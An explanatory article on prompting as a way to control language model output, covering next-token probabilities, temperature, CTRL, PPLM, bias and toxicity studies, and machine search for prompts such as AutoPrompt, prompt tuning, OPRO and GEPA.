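# Prompting as a way to control what language models write

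## How a language model continues a prompt

A prompt is all the text that a language model receives before it begins to write. Users and developers choose that text to control the topic, tone, language and length of what the model writes. Prompt engineering is the practice of designing and testing prompts, and the study of how to do so. Prompting is the most common way to control language models, largely because it requires only writing. Adapting a model to a new task used to require further training on labeled examples, which took data, computing power and specialist staff. Now a marketing team can redirect the same model by rewriting a paragraph, as Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining prompt*. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day by July 2025.

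A prompt can be one sentence in a chat box, but in a commercial product it is usually a much longer sequence that combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, descriptions of tools and the user's request. Models keep no memory between calls, so the software has to resend everything relevant at every turn. The model continues the sequence in the same way whatever the prompt contains.

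### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average for the company's Claude models at about 3.5 English characters per token. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically some tens of thousands of them, and at each step it computes a probability for every one: the probability that this token comes next. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens written after the prompt, the probability of the token at position t is

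p(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Everything to the right of the bar is the context, that is, the prompt plus the text written so far. The context has a maximum length, the context window, and text that falls outside it has no effect on the next token. Multiplying the terms for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

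*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines controlled writing with almost the same product, but with a condition C in place of the prompt. C is the set of attributes that the text should have, such as a cheerful tone. This difference matters because a model computes the probability of a text given the words of the prompt, not given the attribute itself. The prompt "Write cheerfully" produces cheerful text only to the extent that training has made cheerful text probable after that instruction.

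*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains how a model computes the probabilities. The network compresses the context into one vector h, a list of thousands of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the inner product of that vector with h is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network computes h and what the token vectors are (GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights). The weights stay fixed after training, so a new prompt affects the probabilities only through h. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability marks a continuation as typical of the language the model has learned and doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

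### A worked example

A prefix is a prompt, or the opening part of one, that the model simply continues. Two examples are "After the storm the river ran high, and the bank was" and "She had asked for a loan, and the bank was". This example assumes that only four words can come next, and all its numbers are invented.

| Next word | River prefix | Loan prefix | River prefix, temperature 0.5 | River prefix, temperature 2 |
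|---|---|---|---|---|
| muddy | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| steep | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| closed | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| willing | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

Both prefixes end in the same four words, and the same weights produce both columns. The columns differ only because one prefix mentions a river and the other a loan several words earlier. One influential account describes this as Bayesian inference, with the prompt as evidence about what kind of document is being written.

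Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured shifts of this kind in real models. They had Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. Then they ran the same poems through the model again after different prompts. The token probabilities moved by 0.010 on average when the new prompt was a reworded request for a poem, and by 0.034 when it presented the poem and asked for a rating. When the team tried more wordings, the difference between the two kinds of prompt shrank to a factor of about 1.8, because some rewordings of the request moved the probabilities further than the first had. Every rating prompt still caused a larger shift than any rewording did.

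The software draws the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per word, with the length of each piece proportional to the word's probability. After the river prefix, the software draws "muddy" 60% of the time and "closed" about 4% of the time.

Temperature, written T, is a setting that adjusts the probabilities of the possible next tokens before one is sampled. It divides every logit by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1 again. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, as the last two columns of the table show. Temperature never changes the ranking. "Muddy" stays ahead of "willing" at every setting, and only a different context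 or a different model can reverse them.

Always taking the most probable token tends to produce flat text that falls into repetitive loops. Most chat systems therefore draw at random from the more probable tokens, for example from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.9 or 0.95. A prompt makes some texts more likely than others but doesn't determine which one the model writes, so a single output is weak evidence of how well the prompt works. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

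### The direct and the indirect route

Each word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next word. Suppose the sentence about the bank continues with "muddy and slick" (the numbers here are again invented). After the river prefix, the three words have a probability of 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.036. After the loan prefix, they have a probability of 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.00045. The river prefix makes the phrase 80 times as probable, and "muddy" alone accounts for a factor of 60. Once "muddy" is in the context, "slick" is nearly as probable after the loan prefix as after the river prefix.

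A prompt influences later text both directly and indirectly. The direct influence is through attention, the operation by which the network weighs all earlier tokens, including the prompt's, each time it computes the next one. The indirect influence is through the text the model has already written in response to the prompt, which also affects what it writes next. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) separates the two by placing the same human-written continuation after two different prompts. Since the continuation is identical, any remaining difference in the network's internal state must come directly from the prompts.

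Xiang let two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m, write freely, then gave a simple classifier only a short window of words from around the 512th token. The classifier could still tell which of two languages the prompt had been in, with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia, where guessing gives 0.5. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. But when the continuation was held the same, the effect of the prompt's language on Pythia's internal state faded about as fast as the effect of a single changed word. The most likely explanation is that the prompt acts indirectly. It makes the first few words more likely to be in its language, and every later word then follows a text already in that language. The test covered only three scenes, with 32 texts per prompt, and between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 texts per scene switched language along the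 way.

The indirect route can also work against a prompt, because a stray word becomes part of the context for the words that follow. By Aboulalaâ's rough calculation, if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text sampled without a cut-off to exclude unlikely tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and the rest of the text will continue from that mistake.

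### Kinds of model and kinds of prompt

The wording a prompt needs depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, so it continues an instruction as it would any other text. Marklová and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B tended not to write a poem on request until they formatted the prompt as an exchange between a user and an assistant. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to do what a prompt asks, and nearly all public chat systems use one.

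A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation with the user. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, for example, a developer instructs the model to act as a math tutor for a ninth-grade student, and those instructions take precedence if the student asks for something that conflicts with them. The model learns this precedence in training. The network receives the developer's instructions and the student's question as parts of one token sequence, and its architecture does not separate them.

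A few-shot prompt contains worked examples of the output the user wants. To get formal prose, a user might supply two casual sentences, each followed by a formal version, and then a third casual sentence for the model to convert. The examples do not change the model's weights, and they affect its output only while they are in the context.

### Other means of control

Prompting changes the context. Its main alternatives each intervene at a different point between the context and the finished word.

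Fine-tuning trains a model further, changing its weights so that it reproduces the patterns of the new training data. The change persists whatever the next prompt contains. According to *Manipulating Transformer-Based Models* (2025), prompting and lightweight forms of fine-tuning became the prevalent methods once large pretrained models were available.

Developers can also change the sampling step by altering the logits or probabilities just before a token is drawn, without changing the context or the weights. Adjusting the temperature is a blunt way to do this. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) describes a more selective method from 2021 called GeDi. It uses a separate classifier to estimate how well each candidate token fits the desired attribute, and these estimates guide the choice.

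Activation steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between the context and the logits. It usually adds a fixed vector to them while the model writes. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), the method is based on the premise that the network already encodes the information needed for the desired output, so no retraining is necessary.

In practice, these methods are used together. When someone types a prompt into a chat system, the text it produces depends on the prompt, the model's fine-tuning, and the sampling settings, which the developer has usually chosen.

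### How to judge control

The target attribute is the property that the prompt or other intervention should set. For each of these methods, we can ask whether the text gets that attribute, what else changes, and how long the effect lasts.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats the first two questions geometrically. It scores a text on several attributes, such as reading difficulty and length, each from 0 to 1, so that every text is a point in space and every request is a movement from one point to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.5 for length, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 and the length unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 and 0.8. Difficulty has risen by 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the paper calls this shortfall, a quarter of the requested change, miscalibration.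 Length has also risen by 0.3, which the user didn't request. The paper measures this side effect as a share of the total distance moved, here 0.3 out of 0.42, or about 0.7. A test that scored only difficulty would miss the side effect and rate the rewrite as fairly successful.

Another possible side effect is worse writing. Liang and colleagues give the example of a reply to someone who wants advice on growing tomatoes: "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." The reply is on topic but of little use. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), activation steering matched or beat prompting at giving a model personality traits, but the coherence of the text scored 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

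How long control lasts is a bigger concern for prompts than for altered weights or steering vectors. Altered weights affect every token, and so does a steering vector for as long as the software keeps adding it. A prompt is a fixed piece of text at the start of a growing context, and studies since 2024 have measured its influence weakening over time, an effect known as drift. Detecting drift requires scoring the same attribute at several points in a long text or conversation, so a test that ends after one reply, like the rewriting task of Chang and colleagues, cannot detect it.

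## 2019–2020: prefixes and control codes on models that only continue text

In 2019 the leading language models were base models, which users controlled by writing the opening of a text for the model to continue. The common view was that such a prefix controlled the topic loosely, and that firm control needed something more. Keskar, McCann and colleagues wrote in *CTRL* (2019) that a prompt could provide only "a rough guide or starting point".

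### GPT-2: style, topic and a cue for summaries

Much of this discussion concerned GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next token in about 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called it "chameleon-like" because its output took on the style and subject of the text it received. On subjects common in the training pages, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of its texts were reasonable. On technical or obscure subjects it could do poorly, and some texts switched topic for no apparent reason. For closer control, OpenAI suggested fine-tuning, for example on Amazon reviews, so that a user could set the star rating and product category. Alec Radford, who worked on the model, told VentureBeat that GPT-2 did better the more context it had, and that even capitalization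 helped.

In the technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made the bolder suggestion that a prefix could select a task as well as a topic. They reasoned that web pages contain many tasks that someone has already carried out. For instance, a news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English translation. A model that predicts such pages well has in effect learned p(output | input, task), and a user can specify the task by imitating the way web pages present it.

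To get a summary, the team gave GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR:", the abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people put before a summary online. The model generated 100 tokens, and the team used the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The average score was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it, so the cue clearly changed what kind of text followed. The summaries were still bad. Three random sentences from the article scored 20.98, its first three sentences scored 31.55, and GPT-2 often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

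These scores are for a base model from 2019. Someone who wants a summary from an instruction-tuned model can ask for one. Researchers kept searching for cues like "TL;DR:" for some years, and from 2020 they used software to find them or trained prefixes made of numbers instead of words.

An informal forum post, *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, illustrates how uneven the control was, with GPT-2 copying a style from its prefix but failing to pick up a simple rule. Given some lines of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, GPT-2 wrote a good continuation that kept repeating the poem's "Moloch in X!" pattern. The author then gave it 20 worked examples of a simple task, answering yes or no to whether a noun such as "humour" or "corruption" names something good. Half of the example answers were yes, but GPT-2 answered "No" 37 times out of 40, and its accuracy was no better than chance.

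### CTRL: labels learned in training

Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research tried to make control firmer by building it into the training. They trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion weights, on 140 gigabytes of text from sources that included Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg's books, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums. They began every training passage with a control code that named its source or genre, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews, Horror or Legal. CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c. This is the same product of token probabilities as for an ordinary prompt, with the code in place of the prompt.

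Training adjusted the weights to minimize the loss, the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c) over all tokens xᵢ in the data, where c is the control code. Each code preceded every passage from its source during training, so its association with that source is explicit. An ordinary prefix indicates the kind of document only through its wording, which may fit several kinds.

The same prefix therefore led to different texts under different codes. After "A knife", the code Horror produced a scene with screaming and a spider, while Reviews produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. CTRL continued "My neighbor is" with a personal grievance under Relationships and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. Users could combine codes, for example by adding a rating of 1.0 or 5.0 to Reviews. Web addresses also worked as codes, because many training documents began with the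 address they came from. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

The team also used the model to estimate which source a sentence most resembles. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code c given a sentence x, p(c | x), is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), and they gave every code the same prior probability p(c). For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Removing the final period changed the top source to a forum for simple explanations, an early example of prompt sensitivity.

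The main drawback was that the codes had to be chosen before training, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. A user who wanted an attribute that no code covered had to go back to writing prefixes. This restriction largely no longer matters with instruction-tuned models, since users can describe the genre or the rating in ordinary words.

### PPLM: steering a model while it writes

A few months after CTRL, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, proposed a method that leaves the weights of the language model as they are. A language model computes p(x), the probability of a text x. Someone who wants a text with attribute a needs p(x | a) instead, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

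p(x | a) = p(a | x) p(x) / p(a) ∝ p(a | x) p(x)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(a) is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. The language model supplies p(x). A second, much smaller model, the attribute model, supplies p(a | x), the probability that a given text has the attribute.

In a made-up example, the prompt "The issue focused on" has only two possible continuations, one about the police with a probability of 0.9 and one about a rocket launch with a probability of 0.1. An attribute model for the topic of space gives them 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the two values for each continuation gives 0.045 and 0.09. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, the rocket text has a probability of two thirds, up from one tenth.

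Real texts are far too numerous to list and rescale like this. PPLM therefore approximates the result by nudging the language model before each token. The simplest attribute model is a bag of words, a list of words w₁ to wₖ that stands for a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model currently gives to those words as the next token:

log p(a | x) = log [p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ)]

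If the words on the list for space were "orbit", "rocket" and "planet", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the score would be log 0.04. For sentiment, which is harder to capture in a word list, the team trained a one-layer classifier on movie reviews.

For each new token, the language model first runs as usual and the attribute model computes its score. The software then works backward through the network to find the gradient of the score, that is, the direction in which small changes to the activations would raise it fastest. PPLM changes only the stored activations that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. If H stands for these activations, ΔH for the change to them and g for the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH, the update is

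ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

where α sets the size of the step, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and γ controls how strongly the update is scaled by that length. ΔH starts at zero, and the software repeats the update 3 to 10 times. The model then recomputes the next-token probabilities from H + ΔH, the software draws a token from them, and the procedure begins again for the token after that.

Raising the attribute score alone would soon make the text unnatural, so PPLM has two safeguards. First, the update penalizes moving the next-token probabilities far from those of the unmodified model. Second, before drawing a token, the software blends the new probabilities p̃ with the original ones p by computing p̃ᵐ × p¹⁻ᵐ and rescaling, with m usually between 0.8 and 0.95. Finally, it can produce several texts and keep the one with the highest attribute score.

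Changing the activations did more than insert words from the list. In a text steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first word from the list. The team tested the method on a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, generating 420 texts per variant from 20 prefixes and seven topics. For sentiment they used 15 prefixes. Human annotators judged whether each text had the target attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

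| Method | On topic | Intended sentiment | Fluency, topic texts | Fluency, sentiment texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, single text | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| PPLM, single text | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.52 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 76.7% | 3.63 | 3.54 |

PPLM and CTRL scored about the same. The CTRL figures are from a separate round of judgments, in which PPLM scored 56.0% for topic and 70.0% for sentiment. Picking the best of several ordinary GPT-2 texts improved topic scores only a little, because few of the texts were about space or religion. It improved sentiment scores as much as steering a single text did, because many ordinary texts are already positive or negative.

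The 11.1% is how often GPT-2 wrote on the right topic without being asked to, since the prefixes were phrases like "The issue focused", which don't name the topic. It is not the success rate of prompting, because Dathathri and colleagues did not test a prefix that asked for the topic. Later researchers compared dedicated control methods with plain prompts on newer models, and the prompts worked better.

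PPLM was also slow. When Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested it for *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), it took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Its successor, PPCM, moved the extra work into small modules that developers train in advance. According to *Every picture tells a story* (2022), which adapted PPCM to write stories about images, PPCM requires no further computation during writing and produces more fluent text. Activation steering with a fixed vector also avoids computing gradients for every token.

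### Unwanted steering

A prefix can also push a text in a direction its writer did not intend. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, tested this with prefixes that differed only in the group they named. They wrote five templates about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as". They replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person. A small version of GPT-2 and an older Google model each generated 500 texts per group for each of the two topics, or 6,000 texts per model.

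Ordinary sentiment scores missed much of the problem. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues created a new measure called regard, which is how positively or negatively a sentence makes a group appear. They had people label sentences for regard and trained a classifier on 212 of them. The classifier was right nearly 80% of the time, but the test set had only 30 sentences, so small differences in its scores mean little.

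GPT-2's texts about respect were more negative for Black people than for White people, for gay people than for straight people, and for men than for women. With the occupation templates, the texts were again more negative for Black people and gay people, but those about women were now more negative than those about men and often included the word "prostitute". Whether naming a group in a prefix makes the text more or less negative can thus depend on the other words in the prefix. The Google model showed smaller gaps overall.

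GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, showed a related effect. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words. A male word was more likely for 83% of the occupations. Adding "competent" before the occupation lowered the average logarithm of the female-to-male ratio from −1.11 to −2.14. If these are natural logarithms, the typical odds in favor of a male word rose from about 3 to 1 to more than 8 to 1. Adding "incompetent" instead hardly changed the odds.

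None of these figures describes a current model, but researchers are still studying the question, now with more detailed prompts. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), models such as Llama-3.3 write as characters with an assigned gender, occupation and personality. One sample is a diary in Hindi by a male babysitter with psychopathic traits.

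Gehman and colleagues studied unwanted steering on a larger scale. They used Perspective API, an automatic tool that estimates the probability that readers would find a text rude or disrespectful, and called a text toxic if it scored at least 0.5. They took 100,000 sentences from a collection of English web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the prompts, averaging about 12 tokens, and about 77,000 of them were nontoxic. Five model configurations then wrote 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.

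The probability that at least one of the 25 texts was toxic was between 0.44 and 0.60 after a harmless prompt and between 0.82 and 0.90 after a toxic one. Someone who read a single continuation would see toxic text less often than these figures suggest. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's figure of 0.48 would correspond to about 2.6% per text, which would still be far too high for a product with many users. The harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off in the middle of a phrase such as "full of". Perspective API agreed with the researchers on only 80% of a sample of machine-written texts, and such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority group.

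One of the five configurations, CTRL with its Wikipedia code, produced considerably less toxic text than the other models when it wrote without a prompt. A harmless prompt of a dozen tokens canceled most of this benefit. Its toxicity figure was then 0.44, compared with 0.50 for CTRL with a code for general web text.

The team also tried to make GPT-2 safer. Its original figure for harmless prompts was 0.48. Adding a CTRL-style "nontoxic" label lowered it to 0.44, banning a list of offensive words lowered it to 0.43, and further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 0.23. PPLM had the best result, 0.17, but it was so slow that the team generated only 10 texts per prompt and used a tenth of the prompts. With 25 texts the figure could have been as high as 0.37, so it isn't clear that PPLM beat further training.

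A year later *GLaM* (2021) reported that, in a newer model, the toxicity of the continuation closely followed that of the prompt. In the original human-written sentences, the toxicity of the two halves was almost unrelated, partly because of how Gehman and colleagues had selected them, so the model was not simply copying how people write. Developers have since trained models to avoid toxic text, and later tests found that prompts barely raise the toxicity of what these models write.

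### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had already changed what people expected of a prompt by the time of the toxicity study. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested the model, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, without fine-tuning. Their few-shot prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 worked examples, as many as fit into the context window of 2,048 tokens, followed by one unsolved case. For comparison, they also tested prompts with a single example and prompts with an instruction but no examples.

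When the researchers gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a proposed news story, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet, with replies and follow-up tweets. When they instead gave it three real news articles followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, it reliably wrote short articles in the style of news. About 80 Americans tried to tell these articles from human-written ones and were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With articles from a deliberately poor model, participants were right 86% of the time.

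Examples could also convey a format that is hard to express in a plain prefix. In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 had often produced a word that continued the sentence well but could not end it, because nothing in the prefix showed that only one word was missing. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved examples before them. This raised GPT-3's accuracy to 86.4%, from 76.2% when it continued the passage without examples. With only one example, accuracy was 72.5%, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern. The same format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the study, which had 125 million weights, by almost 20 points, so the weak control seen in 2019 was partly due to model size.

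The comparison with fine-tuning was closest on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 32 examples per task in the prompt, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. That was slightly higher than the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, but well below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. On one of the tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

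These results are all for a base model from 2020. With an instruction-tuned model, someone who wants a news article no longer has to supply three example articles first. Examples can still show a format or style that is hard to describe.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognizing tasks it had already learned in training. They thought this probably varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it had probably never seen some of the word-scrambling puzzles the team invented, and it could rarely solve those without examples.

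## From 2020: prompts found by machine search

People found cues such as "TL;DR:" by guessing what a model would respond to. Since 2020 researchers have also treated the prompt as something to optimize, much as training optimizes the weights. They take a model with fixed weights and n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ, and search for the prompt p that maximizes the average score

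(1/n) × [s(M(p, x₁), y₁) + … + s(M(p, xₙ), yₙ)]

Here M(p, xᵢ) is the text the model writes after the prompt p and the input xᵢ, and s is that text's score, usually from 0 to 1. The score could measure formality or sentiment, but most of the studies below scored whether answers were correct.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, too many to test them all, so the methods differ mainly in how they choose which ones to test.

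### AutoPrompt: swapping tokens by gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. To classify a movie review, the software adds a few "trigger" tokens and a blank after the review. For each class, it then adds up the model's probabilities for several words that could fill the blank, such as "marvelous" for positive, and picks the class with the larger total.

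The trigger tokens are the same for every review, and the software finds them by repeated swaps. For one trigger position, it computes the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to that token's vector. Replacing a token with vector v by one with vector w changes the log-probability by roughly (w − v) · g. Since v is the same for every candidate, the software can rank the whole vocabulary by w · g after one forward and backward pass through the network. The estimate is rough because the gradient is reliable only for small changes, and a swap can change the vector a lot. The software therefore runs the model on each of the best 10 to 100 candidates and keeps the one that works best. It repeats this many times and returns the prompt with the best result on held-out examples.

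For RoBERTa, the search found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With those words after the review, the model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the researchers' own "this movie was". BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. These comparisons used only one handwritten prompt, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored higher, at 96.7%. On a test of factual knowledge, the machine-made prompts got the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts.

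### Soft prompts

Searching over words is awkward because tokens are discrete, so a computer cannot improve a word by small adjustments. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) avoided this problem by training a soft prompt, a prefix of number vectors that does not correspond to readable text.

In prefix-tuning, the network takes the activations at the prefix positions from a table of trainable numbers covering every layer, instead of computing them from tokens. Later tokens attend to these activations as they would to those of real words. Gradient descent adjusts the table to raise log p(y | prefix, x), where x is the input and y the desired output, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training the table directly was unstable, so Li and Liang generated it from a smaller table through an extra network, which they discarded after training.

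In tests of prefix-tuning, GPT-2 turned data into sentences, for example "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into "Starbucks serves coffee." Prefix-tuning trained only 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights, yet it did about as well as fine-tuning on three datasets. The frozen model could evidently do such tasks, but plain English instructions had failed to get it to do them in preliminary tests. Prefix-tuning did less well than fine-tuning at summarizing news with another model, BART. On a version of ROUGE, it scored 35.05 with 0.1% of the parameters and 36.05 with 2%, while fine-tuning scored 37.25.

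A few months later, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant simplified the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). Their version, called prompt tuning, trains only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the network computes everything above them as usual. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five tokens has just 20,480 numbers.

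On SuperGLUE, the set of language-understanding tasks that OpenAI had used to test GPT-3, prompt tuning scored lower than fine-tuning for small versions of T5. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. At that size even a soft prompt of a single token worked well, while most smaller versions needed about 20. A prompt-tuned version of T5 also beat GPT-3 given few-shot prompts, which was more than 220 times as large.

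Freezing the weights also helped when the test material differed from the training material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, prompt tuning scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, while fine-tuning scored 54.3. On most of the other datasets, the two methods scored within two points of each other. Lester and colleagues suggest that a small soft prompt is less able to memorize quirks of the training data.

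They also looked for the real tokens closest to each trained vector. The neighbors of a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the sequence as a whole made little sense. Training a soft prompt also requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and the result doesn't carry over to other models as text does.

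### Models that write prompts

As models became better at following written instructions, researchers began to let a model write the candidate prompts. The candidates stay readable, and the search needs only the model's outputs. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which a model proposes instructions for a task and the software selects the best. The selected instructions matched or outperformed those written by human annotators on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

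APE generates and selects prompts without analyzing why they fail. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) added this analysis. In its method, a model criticizes the current prompt in words, using a small batch of data, and then edits the prompt to address the criticism. The method keeps several promising prompts at a time and develops each further.

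OPRO, introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), gives a model a description of the task along with earlier prompts and their scores, and the model writes new prompts. The software scores these and adds them to the record, repeating the process until the scores stop improving or it reaches a step limit. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the best OPRO prompts outperformed human-designed ones by up to 8%.

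The gain depended on a capable model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the procedure with Meta's smaller Llama 2 models and compared the results with those from the standard phrase "Let's think step by step".

| Model | Standard phrase | Standard phrase and two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 24.26% | 24.87% | 29.81% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 32.75% | 37.15% | 31.24% |
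| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 39.35% | 48.67% | 27.98% |

The search chose the prompt "The correlation is present" for the largest of the three models, although the phrase has no obvious bearing on math problems. It chose the same prompt for the smallest model, where it happened to help.

### DSPy and GEPA

Many applications chain several model calls, each with its own prompt, so changing one prompt alters the next call's input. Omar Khattab and colleagues built DSPy, a programming framework, for such chains. Developers declare what each call takes in and returns, and an optimizer then writes the prompts by running the whole chain and scoring the final result. One of its optimizers, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and worked examples together.

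*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a project that included Khattab, combined this setting with written criticism. One of its test systems answers questions that require two searches. The call that writes the second query starts with a bare prompt: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts for the chain. In every round, it picks a candidate and one of its prompts to revise, then runs the chain on a small batch of examples. It collects the models' outputs, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A model uses this material to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the revised candidate does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate set of examples. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average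 score on that set.

A search that always revises the best candidate tends to get stuck, so GEPA also keeps candidates that lead on only a few examples. If candidate A has the top score on three examples and candidate B on a fourth, GEPA revises A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, even if B's average is much lower. It drops any candidate that another equals or beats on every example. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best candidate.

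The main tests covered six tasks, including math, following instructions, and answering questions that require several searches. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights.

| Method | Average, Qwen3 8B | Average, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
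| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the system per task, and GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO still scored higher on one set of competition math problems, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, with an average score of 62.03.

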